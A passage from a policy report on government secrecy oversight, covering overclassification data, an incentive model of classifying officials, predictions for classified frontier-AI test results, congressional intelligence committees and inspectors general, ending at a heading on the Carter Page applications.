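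Inspectors general have looked at more ordinary documents. The Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010 told them to evaluate their own agencies, and 13 of them did so, mostly in 2013 and again in 2016. They read 3,797 documents and emails in all. CIGIE gives these results for overclassification:

| Agency | Round | Sample | Overclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 2013 | 220 documents | 23, about 10% (the count includes other misclassification) |
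| State | 2013 | 34 documents | 1, about 3% |
| Agency for International Development | 2013 | 21 documents | None |
| Energy | 2016 | 232 documents and emails | At most 17, about 7% |
| Transportation | 2016 | Documents from two branches | About 7.5% and 3.5% |

The Energy figure is a maximum because CIGIE describes the 17 documents once as overclassified and once as having "major errors", which included wrong declassification instructions.

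The Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG 2013) found no indications of widespread misclassification in a sample of documents from fiscal year 2012. The audit also counted 357 marking errors in 141 documents, according to Courthouse News. Inspectors mostly find errors like these, such as a missing name or date, which don't show that a document should have been public.

ISOO's latest inspections call for the same caution, because their error rate doesn't measure overclassification. In fiscal year 2024 the office visited five agencies and found errors or discrepancies in 34% of the 161 documents it read. The most common problem was a missing list of sources. Some documents had the wrong duration of classification, which could mean they were set to stay classified too long.

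Inspections that found overclassification rates of 10% or less probably understate the problem. Inspectors normally pass a document that follows its classification guide, even if the guide covers too much. At the Environmental Protection Agency, an inspector general questioned parts of a scientific report that had been classified even though the report raised doubts about whether releasing some of its data would threaten national security. The inspector general accepted the security office's explanation of the threat. Auditors at one department lacked the clearances to see the sources behind 33 of the 49 documents they had sampled.

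FAS's *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* argues that the Defense Department's inspector general should have consulted critics of the classification system, including members of Congress, and examined why the department fails to declassify historically valuable records on time. Auditors who review only recent documents won't find the ones that should have been declassified twenty years ago.

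### Why nobody knows the true rate

People who have worked inside the system guess much higher. In 2004 Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, told a House subcommittee that about half of classified information might be overclassified. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, said about three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been secret. Rodney McDaniel, who had been executive secretary of Ronald Reagan's National Security Council, thought only about 10% of classification protected legitimate secrets.

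These people had read a great deal of classified material, so their guesses deserve some weight. But none of them had drawn a sample, and they probably didn't all mean the same thing by "overclassification". Kean was also reading about attacks that had already happened, so some of the material may have lost its sensitivity.

Measuring the true rate of overclassification would require a random sample of all classified documents, judged by people with no stake in the answer, but the government has no reliable list to sample from. One agency told ISOO that it had created hundreds of classified documents, and inspectors found that most were replies to emails or forwarded copies. In 2013, 10 of the 13 inspectors general found problems with the statistics their agencies reported. Spending figures may also be unreliable. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on security clearance investigations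 in 2021, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024, and ISOO couldn't tell whether the spending or the accounting had changed.

Even with a perfect sample, people would disagree about how much is overclassified, because whether disclosure "could reasonably be expected" to cause damage is a judgement. An official may have been right about the risk even if the document is released and causes no harm. The appeals figures are probably too high and the inspection figures probably too low, so the true rate could be anywhere from a few per cent to well over half.

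### Why officials classify too much

Justice Department staff told their inspector general that they would most likely classify something if they were in doubt. They weren't very worried about overclassifying, and some said it had no consequences. The order requires them not to classify when the doubt is significant, but their behaviour makes sense for them.

Suppose an official must decide whether to withhold a document. Let p be the chance that releasing it causes harm, L the penalty the official suffers if it does, and c the penalty for keeping it secret needlessly. The official withholds the document when

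pL > c, or equivalently p > c/L.

Society has different things at stake. If H is the harm to everyone and B is the value of disclosure, society should withhold the document when

pH > B, or equivalently p > B/H.

Suppose, for illustration, that L = 100, c = 1, H = 100 and B = 20. The official withholds any document with more than a 1% chance of causing harm, whereas society would want to withhold only those with more than a 20% chance. If the documents are spread evenly between a 0% and a 30% chance of harm, the official withholds those from 1% to 30%, a range of 29 points. Those from 1% to 20%, a range of 19 points, should have been public. They make up 19/29, or about 66%, of what the official withholds.

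The official in this example is honest and estimates every risk correctly. The excess secrecy comes entirely from the gap between c/L and B/H.

Raising c, the penalty for needless secrecy, from 0 to 1 lowers the needless share by only about one percentage point, from 67%. Raising it to 10 cuts the share to 50%, and at 20 the share falls to zero because the official's threshold matches society's. Doubling the penalty for a harmful release, a natural reaction to a leak, has little effect because the official was already withholding nearly everything.

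The share of secrecy that is needless also depends on the kind of documents the official handles. If the chance of harm were spread evenly from 0% to 90%, as it might be for working attack prompts, only about 21% of the secrecy would be needless. If the chance never exceeded 20%, as might be true of legal definitions and procedures handled by the same office, all of the secrecy would be needless.

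The model leaves a lot out. Many officials never estimate p, because they copy a marking or accept the one their email program suggests. Some withhold even more because a document would embarrass them, while others withhold less because they want publicity for their work. Much of the needless secrecy in the model would be legal, because the order's basic standards concern only damage and don't require the official to weigh the value of disclosure. The 66% figure therefore isn't an estimate of overclassification in the legal sense.

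### Reforms since the Moynihan Commission

In 1997 a bipartisan commission under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan recommended that Congress govern classification by statute and that officials weigh the benefit of disclosure against the need for secrecy. Congress never passed such a law. Reformers have mostly relied on tools that presidents had already written into executive orders.

Automatic declassification has the best record. Clinton's order of April 1995 made release the default by providing for old records to become public at 25 years unless an agency got an exemption. ISOO's *1996 Report to the President* counted almost half a billion pages of historical records that agencies had declassified since 1980, close to half of them in fiscal year 1996. Agencies also cut the number of officials with original classification authority by almost 1,000.

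But 25 years is a long time, and agencies don't always use the chance to release records earlier. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) complains that a 7,000-word summary of presidential intelligence briefings before the 9/11 attacks is still classified, although the 9/11 Commission wanted it released. Seventeen of the commission's interview transcripts are also still classified. The board, which Congress created in 2000, can only recommend that the president release these records.

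Portion marking requires the writer to mark each paragraph separately, so that one secret sentence doesn't make a whole report secret. The idea is sensible, but people carry it out badly. At the Agency for International Development, inspectors found an 86% error rate in portion marking in 2016. Even correct marking can spread secrecy. A paragraph that combines Secret and unclassified facts is marked Secret, and a writer who later borrows an unclassified fact from it may mark that fact Secret too.

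People who hold classified information also have a right to challenge its classification, and the order protects them from retribution. Few use this right. When the Defense inspector general surveyed 1,988 officials who classify documents, 83% knew that the department encouraged challenges, but only 135 said they had made one, even informally. In fiscal year 2024 the appeals panel received one such case from the whole government, brought by somebody at the NSA. The panel upheld the classification but told the agency to mark the information in finer detail.

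Outsiders face a long queue instead. The panel had 221 pending appeals in 2010, 1,286 in 2019 and about 1,200 in 2024. In 2024 it decided 14 appeals and closed another 44 on administrative grounds. At that pace, it would need about 20 years to clear the queue even if nobody filed another appeal. Two of the cases it decided that year have case numbers from 2014 and 2015. Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017) calls the panel an important corrective but says its good example has had no appreciable effect on some agencies' practices.

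The order allows agencies to reprimand, suspend or remove people who knowingly, wilfully or negligently classify information improperly, and the 2010 law lets them pay cash awards for accurate classification. In two rounds of reviews, no inspector general reported that an agency had used either power. In the model's terms, c has stayed close to zero, so it isn't surprising that training and better forms have achieved little. For example, the share of sampled Defense documents with errors fell only from 70% to 63% between 2013 and 2016.

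The newest reform is the use of software to help classify and declassify documents. By June 2024, the State Department had used AI to help review 450,000 diplomatic cables for declassification. On 5 October 2026, Deputy Secretary of War Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of AI tools that also help officials classify documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. In an earlier notice about the tools, the Air Force blamed outdated programs for high error rates and frequent overclassification, and mentioned a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. By late November, the Pentagon was rolling out a new system for handling classified information, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026).

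Software could clear backlogs that people never will and apply one standard everywhere. It could also make overclassification worse, because a program that learns from past decisions will reproduce their caution. An older marking tool in the Energy Department's classified email system labelled every message at the highest level the system allowed, whatever the message contained.

### What to expect of AI secrets

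Frontier AI has no classification record long enough to study. But the officials who classify information about it follow the same rules and face the same incentives as those who classify other information, which suggests four predictions.

The first classification guides for AI will probably be too broad. Staff use a guide to determine which facts are secret, at what level and for how long. In fiscal year 2024, ISOO examined nine guides from the Commerce and State departments and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and found that eight lacked something the order requires. Three gave no specific reasons for classifying or left too much to the reader's judgement. Writing a guide for AI is harder than for most subjects because officials don't yet know which facts are dangerous. The easy solution is to classify everything under a phrase as broad as "capabilities of frontier models".

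Executive Order 14409 already classifies the whole benchmarking process, and a broad guide could also hide how many models the government had tested.

Staff will then copy the markings into emails, briefings and budget requests. When the Defense inspector general surveyed 129 people who classify documents this way, 60% had seen similar information classified at different levels. Someone with two sources about the same AI model, one Secret and one unclassified, has little reason to choose the lower marking.

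Officials will rarely downgrade anything, because downgrading takes time and an official who gets it wrong may be blamed. At one agency ISOO visited, four officials with the authority to classify information hadn't made a classification or declassification decision in nearly 15 years. An outsider who appealed in 2026 might get an answer in the late 2030s.

Finally, officials will rarely challenge what companies say must stay confidential. This prediction has the weakest support because it rests only on incentives. A developer that redacts a safety report knows far more about its technology than the official reading it. If the official disputes a redaction and is wrong, the company may suffer and its lawyers will complain. A federal employee who discloses trade secrets without authorisation can even be committing a crime. But if the official accepts a needless redaction, probably nobody will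 ever notice.

AI might also break the pattern, because information about it can stop being sensitive within months. Suppose publishing a test result has a 25% chance of causing harm when the government first tests a model, but only a 2% chance a year later, because companies have fixed the software flaws and several other models can do the same things. In the example above, society would want the result secret at first and public a year later. The official, whose threshold is 1%, would still withhold it. If the result were marked secret for ten years, the public would wait about nine years longer than necessary, even though the original decision was right.

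But fast ageing also makes it easier to set a short deadline. The order lets an official name an event that ends classification, such as the public release of the model. An official who writes the event into the guide once doesn't need to remember to downgrade each document later.

Outsiders may also make some secrets pointless. Once a model is on sale, independent researchers can test it and publish what they find, and an official who withholds a result that anyone can read looks foolish. Developers may also press for release if a favourable government test result helps them sell. Banks and power companies need to know what a new model can do to their networks, and they will complain if nobody tells them. These pressures create consequences for officials who keep needless secrets. In most of the classification system, officials have faced almost none, because nobody was waiting for the documents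 except on a few highly publicised subjects.

The number of AI secrets is also small for now. In a day, a cleared reviewer could read all 60 pages that the government withheld from Protect Democracy.

Fairly simple data would show whether these predictions are right:

| Prediction | What to measure | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Broad guides | How many kinds of AI information each guide covers, and whether it gives a reason and an end date for each | Guides that classify test tasks but leave pass rates and procedures public |
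| Copied markings | A random sample of AI documents, which reviewers from outside the agency judge on their contents instead of their sources | Few documents with a marking that their contents don't deserve |
| Few downgrades | The time from classification to release, and the share of documents that officials release early | Most test results becoming public within a year or two |
| Unchallenged company claims | How many redactions officials question, and how many companies then withdraw | Officials regularly questioning redactions, and companies sometimes giving way |

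The sample needs the most care. If the reviewers only check each document against its classification guide, they will repeat the inspectors general's mistake and pass anything that follows a bad guide. If they look only at documents that somebody has requested, their sample will be unrepresentative, as the appeals panel's is. They should also judge each document both by what officials knew when they classified it and by what is known now, to separate documents that should never have been classified from those that no longer need to be.

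None of this will happen by itself. Hickok (2026) points out in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the order gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. ISOO could in principle inspect AI documents as part of its normal work, but it inspected only five agencies in fiscal year 2024, and it aims to read only about 1% of the documents an agency reports derivatively classifying.

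## Congressional intelligence committees

Members of Congress have more power over American secrets than any inspector or appeals panel. They set intelligence agencies' budgets and write the laws the agencies work under, and the Senate has a procedure for publishing a secret that the president wants to keep. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence and the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence do most of this work. If Congress wanted its own cleared overseers for confidential AI regulation, it would probably start by copying these committees.

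### What the agencies must tell Congress

The Senate created its committee by resolution in 1976 to provide "vigilant legislative oversight", but a resolution of one chamber can't bind the executive branch. President Jimmy Carter ordered the agencies in 1978 to keep both committees "fully and currently informed", and Congress wrote the phrase into law in 1980, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*. The duty covers illegal activities, serious failures, and important activities that an agency is still planning.

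Once an agency decides that an activity is significant enough to report, it generally has 14 days to notify the committees. But the agency makes that decision itself, as the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2019) explains, so the committees depend on the organisations they oversee to tell them about significant activities. Agencies can also cut back their briefings. Good Authority reported that in 2020 the Director of National Intelligence, John Ratcliffe, announced that his agencies would give Congress fewer briefings on election security.

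The rules are stricter for covert action, which means trying to influence events abroad while hiding the American role. The president must sign a written finding that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency, the president can delay the written finding by up to 48 hours. The president can't use a finding to approve something that has already happened or to permit a violation of the Constitution or a statute. The president must normally report the finding to the committees before the operation starts, but Congress can't veto the operation.

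In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the president may tell only eight members of Congress about a covert action: the party leaders in each chamber, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. Congress created this exception for the "Gang of Eight" in 1980, after Carter had tried to rescue American hostages in Iran without telling the committees beforehand. Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested that a president worried about leaks could at least tell a few members. Congress tightened the rules in its intelligence authorisation for 2010, as the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* describes. The president must now give written reasons for limiting notice, and after 180 days must either show the finding to the full committees or explain to them why not.

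Officials sometimes brief only the chair and senior minority member of each committee on sensitive programmes that aren't covert action, usually ones that collect communications. These "Gang of Four" briefings have no basis in statute, and they are oral and leave no written record. The leaders are not legally barred from telling their colleagues what they heard, and the sponsors of the 1980 law expected the eight leaders to decide when to do so. In practice, according to members who took part, any rules about sharing came from the executive.

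Defenders of limited notice say that it protects ongoing operations, and that the notified leaders can still complain to the president or try to cut off funding. Critics reply that a member who can't take notes or consult a lawyer can't oversee anything.

### Money and publication

The intelligence committees authorise intelligence spending every year, with the details in a classified annex, but the appropriations committees provide the money, mainly through their defence subcommittees. In *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, Amy Zegart describes how agencies take advantage of this split by quietly going to the appropriators when the intelligence committees threaten a programme.

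In 2004, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the intelligence committee's senior Democrat, told the Senate that the committee had voted twice, with support from both parties, to end a secret programme, but that the appropriators had overruled it. The *New York Times* reported that the programme was a satellite that could take photographs only in daylight and clear weather, and that its cost had risen from $5 billion to $9.5 billion. Because the programme was secret, its opponents could not attack it by name, as they could have attacked an ordinary weapons programme.

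The appropriators have little time for such details. In fiscal year 2010 the Senate's defence subcommittee had about one professional staff member for every $91 billion it handled, and one senator said it usually got through the whole intelligence bill in about 20 minutes. The 9/11 Commission recommended giving the intelligence committees the power to both authorize and appropriate spending. By the time Zegart wrote, only one such proposal had reached a vote since the attacks. The Senate rejected it 73 to 24, with all but one of the appropriators voting against it.

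The Senate committee also has a way to publish secrets over the president's objection, under Section 8 of its founding resolution. Point of Order (2014), a blog on congressional law, and a report in the Anchorage Daily News (2013) set out the steps:

1. The committee votes that disclosure would serve the public interest.
2. It consults the Senate's majority and minority leaders, a step that the Senate added in 2004.
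3. It notifies the president, who has five days to object. The president must do so personally and in writing, give reasons, and certify that the threat to the national interest outweighs any public interest in disclosure.
4. If the president doesn't object, the committee may publish. Otherwise the dispute can go to the full Senate, which may approve disclosure, reject it or leave the decision to the committee.

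As of August 2014, the full Senate had apparently never voted under Section 8. Some members of the committee didn't know the provision existed. Senator Ron Wyden, who had warned his colleagues in 2011 that the Patriot Act had a secret meaning, told a reporter in 2013 that he hadn't known about it. In 2003, Senator Bob Graham asked the committee to publish more of Congress's inquiry into the 9/11 attacks, including a section on help the hijackers had received inside the United States. The chair and the senior Democrat refused without holding a vote.

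Kate Martin, a civil liberties advocate, argued that an unused power can still help the committee bargain over what to release. That is plausible, although members are unlikely to use the power as leverage if they have forgotten they have it. The House committee can also ask its chamber to consider releasing classified material, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Secret Sessions of the House and Senate*. Individual members have fewer options. When Senator Chris Murphy challenged the classification of a report on the killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, the government's classification appeals panel replied that it wouldn't hear appeals from any member of Congress, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Senator's Challenge to War Powers Secrecy Blocked*.

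### Police patrols and fire alarms

Congress oversees most of the government without examining it often. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for problems by examining a sample of an agency's activities. In "fire alarm" oversight, they rely on other people to notice problems and complain. If a farm agency stops paying subsidies, for example, farmers will quickly call their representatives. Legislators prefer fire alarms because they save time and win gratitude from voters. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) similarly describe committees responding to complaints from groups unhappy with an agency's decisions.

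When a program is secret, the people who would otherwise alert Congress to problems don't know about them. Someone who doesn't know that her phone records are in an NSA database has no reason to call her senator, and no trade association or think tank can study the database on her behalf. In an interview with Good Authority, Zegart said that Congress is therefore "on its own". The committees have to look for problems themselves, which takes knowledge and time.

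Zegart interviewed more than 80 intelligence officials, legislators and staff, nearly all of whom thought oversight was bad and getting worse. She also compared the intelligence committees with others:

| | Intelligence committee | Other committees |
|---|---|---|
| House hearings, 2005 | 23 | Energy and Commerce 77; Oversight 91; Foreign Affairs 104 |
| Bills considered per year, Senate, 1985–2005 | 6 | Foreign Relations 118; Banking 161; Commerce 241 |
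| Senate members serving ten years or more, 1975–2008 | 15% | Armed Services 30%; Banking 31% |
| House members serving ten years or more | 5% | Armed Services 32%; Banking 23% |
| Full-time Senate committee staff, 1977–2007 | Down 15%, from 40 to 34 | Armed Services up 59%; Banking about the same |

Few members have a background in intelligence when they join the committees. Only two of the 535 members of the Congress elected in 2008 had worked in an intelligence agency. Graham, a former chair of the Senate committee, said that learning the basics took half of a member's eight-year term. Members can read classified documents only in a secure room, and one staff member estimated that fewer than half of the members did so.

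Zegart blames elections for weak oversight. Voters rarely care about intelligence, members can't tell them about secret work, and no district depends on intelligence the way Iowa depends on farming. Ambitious legislators have therefore become less likely to serve on the Senate intelligence committee. In 1987, 73% of its members also held top posts in the chamber, but by 2007 only 33% did.

She is also suspicious of the term limits meant to keep members independent, because Congress never imposed any on the armed services committees, whose members could grow just as close to the agencies they oversee. She thinks the limits survived because they let members move on to assignments that win votes. This may be too cynical, since journalists and contractors also watch the armed services, while few others watch intelligence, so a committee that grows too close to its agencies does more harm there.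 The Senate abolished its limit in 2004, but the House kept its own.

Counts of hearings and bills are crude measures of oversight. An intelligence committee may put most of its work into one large bill a year, and Zegart acknowledges that nobody can count the phone calls, or the plans that officials drop because they dread explaining them. Robert Gates, a former Director of Central Intelligence, said in 1993 that intelligence professionals saw congressional oversight as protection against the executive misusing the agency, according to CNAS (2019). Zegart's figures also end around 2010. Still, the gaps in experience are large, and experience matters most to a committee that has no outsiders to consult.

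Scandals are the only "fire alarm" that still prompts Congress to investigate. A scholar quoted by the Congressional Research Service counted five "shocks" that made Congress investigate energetically, from the abuses of the 1970s to the mistaken intelligence on Iraqi weapons. He thought routine oversight between these shocks was rather half-hearted.

### The briefings on warrantless surveillance

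After the attacks of September 2001, the NSA began monitoring, without warrants, the international calls and emails of people in the United States with suspected links to al-Qaeda. The Bush administration told a small group of congressional leaders about the program. Senator Rockefeller attended a briefing on 17 July 2003 and wrote Vice President Dick Cheney a letter by hand the same day. According to CBS News, he said he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the activities and was "neither a technician nor an attorney". Media Matters (2006) quotes him as adding that he couldn't consult staff or counsel. Talking Points Memo reported that he also couldn't discuss the briefing with other senators on the intelligence committee.

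The journalist James Risen, quoted by EFF, found no evidence that Cheney ever replied. The letter stayed private until December 2005, after the press had exposed the programme. Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chair, then said he had heard no objection from Rockefeller in nearly three years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Defends Domestic Spying*. Rockefeller insisted that he had made his concerns known from the start. Voters had no minutes or notes to check either account against.

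The White House may not have been entitled to restrict the briefings this way. Dennis Blair, a later Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate that neither the surveillance nor the CIA's interrogation programme was covert action, so the Gang of Eight rules shouldn't have applied to either. The Federation of American Scientists noted that a former CIA director had given a conflicting account of the interrogation programme.

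Congress wasn't always so passive. In October 2001 President Bush told several departments to brief only eight members on classified matters, an order that almost everyone in Congress opposed. He suspended it after five days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Informing Congress*. Members could fight this restriction because they knew about it, but most knew nothing about the surveillance, which began that autumn.

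### The study of CIA interrogation

The same Senate committee scrutinised the CIA's interrogation of terrorism suspects far more closely, though it started late. By its own account, most of its members first heard about the interrogation methods in September 2006, hours before President Bush told the public about the programme. The inquiry grew out of a 2007 newspaper report that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations.

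Starting in 2009, committee staff reviewed more than six million pages of CIA records. They worked at a secure site the agency provided, and CIA contractors read every page before the staff could see it, the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, told the Senate in March 2014. The study cost $40 million. The committee approved a version of about 6,000 pages in December 2012, but eight months later the CIA was disputing the findings and none of the study was public, the Anchorage Daily News reported.

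In January 2014, CIA staff searched the part of the site's computer network reserved for the committee. They suspected that Senate staff had obtained an internal CIA review of the programme without permission. The CIA's director, John Brennan, at first dismissed Feinstein's complaint about the search. In July the agency's own inspector general found that five employees had improperly accessed the committee's files, and Brennan apologised. A board he appointed recommended no punishment.

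The committee asked the executive to declassify a summary of the study rather than using Section 8 to publish the study itself. They argued about redactions for months, and the committee published about 500 pages in December 2014. The full study, by then more than 6,700 pages long, stayed classified. The summary concluded that the interrogations had been more brutal and less useful than the CIA had claimed. The agency and most of the committee's Republicans disputed this. In 2015 Congress restricted government interrogators to the methods in a public army manual.

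Against the five conditions of oversight, the two cases look like this:

| | Surveillance briefings, 2003 | Interrogation study, 2009–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | An oral briefing | Millions of pages, but years after the events |
| Independence | The White House didn't choose Rockefeller, but it controlled what he heard | The staff worked for the Senate, on a network that the CIA could search |
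| Expertise | No help from staff or lawyers | Staff had years to learn the subject |
| Power to impose consequences | A private letter, apparently without a reply | A change in the law |
| Public visibility | None until the press exposed the programme | A summary, two years after the committee approved the study |

The committee had much the same legal powers in both cases, but by 2009 it also had documents and staff with the time to read them. Even then, the inquiry started only because of a leak to the press, and the organisation under investigation helped decide how much of the findings the public could read.

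### Britain's committee

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has less formal power than the congressional committees. Its nine members come from both houses of Parliament. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, and Parliament appoints them. Ministers can withhold some information, and the committee can normally examine current operations only with the government's agreement. It can't publish over the prime minister's objection. When it investigated the treatment of detainees after 2001, the government refused to let it question some intelligence officers. The committee ended the inquiry early and said so in its 2018 report.

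The prime minister also has control over when reports are published. The committee sent Boris Johnson its report on Russian interference in October 2019, and the public didn't see it until July 2020, after a general election. Still, the members have some independence from the government. In 2020 they elected Julian Lewis as chair instead of the candidate Johnson was widely thought to prefer. The American committees have much stronger formal powers, but the Senate hasn't been willing to use Section 8, so both countries' committees have mostly had to negotiate over what they publish.

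### What a committee for frontier AI would need

A committee could rely on complaints from outsiders to learn of problems with AI models that are already on sale. Outsiders would not see problems with a model that is still inside the company, or know that a classified test had passed a dangerous model, so the committee would have to look for those problems itself.

The intelligence committees may already be entitled to information about the NSA's work under Executive Order 14409, if testing AI models counts as an intelligence activity and the agency considers it significant. But the order also assigns work to the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security, which answer mainly to other committees. The order relies on money that Congress had already approved, as the Congressional Research Service points out, so Congress didn't get its usual chance to ask questions before funding the work.

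One solution would be a single committee of both chambers. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946, had equal numbers from the House and the Senate, built up expertise and could send bills directly to both floors. The 9/11 Commission wanted a similar committee for intelligence. Congress abolished the atomic energy committee in 1977, partly because it helped make atomic energy policy while overseeing the agency that carried it out, which seemed to be a conflict of interest. A joint AI committee could easily have the same problem, since many legislators want American AI companies to succeed as well as to be safe.

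Whatever its form, the committee would need enough cleared technical staff to question a test, and a right to documents as well as briefings. Members of both parties should be able to bring staff and keep notes. The committee would also need real influence over the regulator's budget. Section 8 suggests that a power to publish will go unused if it requires several votes and a confrontation with the president. An annual unclassified report that became public on a fixed date unless the chamber voted to stop it would leave the effort to those who wanted secrecy.

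The bills before Congress contain only some of this. Republican Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) comes closest to a duty to notify. Developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about incidents such as a model evading human control, an attempted theft of weights with a credible chance of success, or a new ability to help make weapons. They would also have to report incidents that only luck had prevented. The department would then have 30 days to inform ten congressional leaders, or 48 hours if a report showed an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm.

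The ten are the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, the Speaker and minority leader of the House, and the chairs of six committees, including both intelligence committees. The bill leaves out the committees' senior minority members, so a party that controlled both chambers would have eight of the ten places. In the Gang of Eight, each party has four. The only committee leaders who knew about an incident might all belong to the president's party. Commerce would also only have to "inform" the ten of each report, which might not mean giving them the text.

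The bill exempts the reports from FOIA and mostly prevents governments from using them to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it. This would encourage companies to report honestly, but it leaves Congress with little it can cite publicly. The bill also focuses on the companies' conduct, so Congress would not learn from the required notifications whether the NSA had set its threshold too high or exempted a favoured developer.

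The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June 2026, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) listed no amendments or later action as of 20 July. The broader *FRONTIER Act* (2026), whose sponsors include three Republicans and three Democrats, was still before the same committee on 9 September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Under its main provisions, as described in *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, developers would report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and a public register would list large frontier developers. The Government Accountability Office, which has no stake in the industry, would also report every year on whether AI auditors remained independent of the companies they audit.

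Other bills give Congress a smaller role. One from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department update Congress once a year, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against dangerous systems, according to a July announcement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). That power needs its own overseer, because officials would probably use it quickly and on secret evidence.

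De Mooy proposes that reviewers who fail to report should have to notify Congress or an inspector general and keep a public log of any waivers. If the lapses continued, the review would expire unless Congress renewed it. Legislators could tell that a report was late without knowing any secrets.

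## Inspectors general, whistleblowers and leaks

The congressional intelligence committees depend largely on the agencies for information. But some of the most important facts about secret programmes have come from inspectors general, and from employees and contractors who complained through legal channels or went to the press without permission.

### An investigator inside the agency

An inspector general heads an office of auditors and investigators inside an agency but doesn't run any of the agency's programmes. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) counted 70 of them in July 2026, including one at the NSA. The president appoints half, with the Senate's consent, and agency heads appoint the rest. Inspectors general can read the agency's records, subpoena documents and hire their own staff. At the larger agencies they also have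 a separate budget, and the president must tell Congress how much they asked for.

An agency head generally can't keep an inspector general's findings from Congress. The inspector general reports to the head twice a year, and the head must send each report to Congress within 30 days, adding comments if necessary but not changing the text. If the inspector general reports a particularly serious problem, the head has seven days. Most inspectors general must also post their audits online within three days of finishing them. The law doesn't explicitly require this of the CIA's inspector general, or of the one who covers the intelligence agencies as a group.

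Agency heads normally can't stop an inspector general's inquiry, but there are exceptions for national security. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, the Secretary of Defense (now usually called the Secretary of War) can forbid the Pentagon's inspector general to start or finish an inquiry that needs information about intelligence, sensitive operational plans or several other subjects. The secretary must first decide that this is necessary to preserve national security interests. The inspector general then has 30 days to tell Congress, and the secretary has another 30 days to explain the decision. Congress could therefore wait two months for the reasons, but it would know sooner that the secretary had stopped an inquiry.

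The Energy Secretary has a similar power over restricted nuclear information and intelligence, according to PolicyRisk's *Additional Provisions with Respect to the Department of Energy* (2026). Secretaries of Defense seem to use their power rarely, if at all. The Daily Beast's *The Signalgate Scandal Could Still Get Much Worse for Pete Hegseth* reported that none had invoked it recently. Still, an inspector general who expects a veto may choose a subject the secretary is less likely to block, and nobody would have to report that choice to Congress.

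Inspectors general can't order an agency to change anything. *Executive Privilege and Inspectors General*, an article in the Texas Law Review, explains that their influence comes mostly from publishing what they find, prompting Congress and the press to criticize the agency, and referring cases to prosecutors.

### What national security reviews have changed

In *Protecting Rights from Within* (2013), Stanford law professor Shirin Sinnar studied how well this influence protects individual rights. Sinnar examined five reviews of counterterrorism practices at the Justice, Homeland Security and Defense departments and the CIA. The reviews varied widely in independence and rigour.

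One of the strongest concerned the FBI's "exigent letters". The FBI can demand some phone and email records by sending a company a national security letter, which doesn't need a judge's approval. But on hundreds of occasions it skipped even this step. In the exigent letters, it told phone companies that they had to comply at once because of an emergency and that it had already requested subpoenas. It had requested none, and sometimes there was no emergency. The customers couldn't sue over letters they didn't know about, and the companies had no reason to reveal that they had bypassed privacy law.

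The Justice Department's inspector general exposed the practice in 2007. The FBI's use of the letters had already fallen sharply once people knew he was investigating, according to *Inspectors General and National Security Oversight* (2012), Sinnar's earlier summary of her work. The FBI then banned them. A follow-up review in 2014 found that the FBI had significantly improved its use of national security letters, though some problems remained (Reason, 2014).

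Two other reviews had more mixed results:

| Review | What changed | What didn't change |
|---|---|---|
| Exigent letters (Justice Department, 2007) | The FBI banned the letters | The FBI claimed a new legal basis for asking companies to hand over records, and by 2012 Congress hadn't acted on the inspector general's request to control it |
| Detention of hundreds of immigrants after September 2001 (Justice Department, 2003) | The government adopted most of the recommended procedures, and the report helped some former detainees win a settlement | No new limits on the power to detain immigrants |
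| Interrogation of terrorism suspects (CIA, 2004) | The report reportedly contributed to the Justice Department's temporary withdrawal of legal support, and later helped persuade an attorney general to reopen criminal investigations | Under new leadership, the department's lawyers approved harsh methods again |

The CIA review found that interrogators had exceeded even the permissive legal advice they had received. They had waterboarded one detainee 183 times, although the agency had said that any repetition would not be substantial. The public saw none of the report until Barack Obama became president. In 2007, while the inspector general was still looking into the abuse of detainees, the CIA investigated his office. The investigation resulted in an ombudsman to hear complaints against him and a new official to check the quality of his work.

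Sinnar concludes that inspectors general are good at uncovering facts and fixing procedures, but that even their stronger reviews seldom led to compensation for victims, consequences for senior officials or tighter limits on what an agency could do. Inspectors general also avoided the question of whether the practices they reviewed were constitutional. She would strengthen them only modestly, because she thinks their inability to enforce recommendations is part of why they feel free to criticise.

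Five reviews can't show how often inspectors general miss an abuse. But the exigent letters are good evidence that an insider with access to files can find things that no court or committee would have found on its own.

### The Carter Page applications

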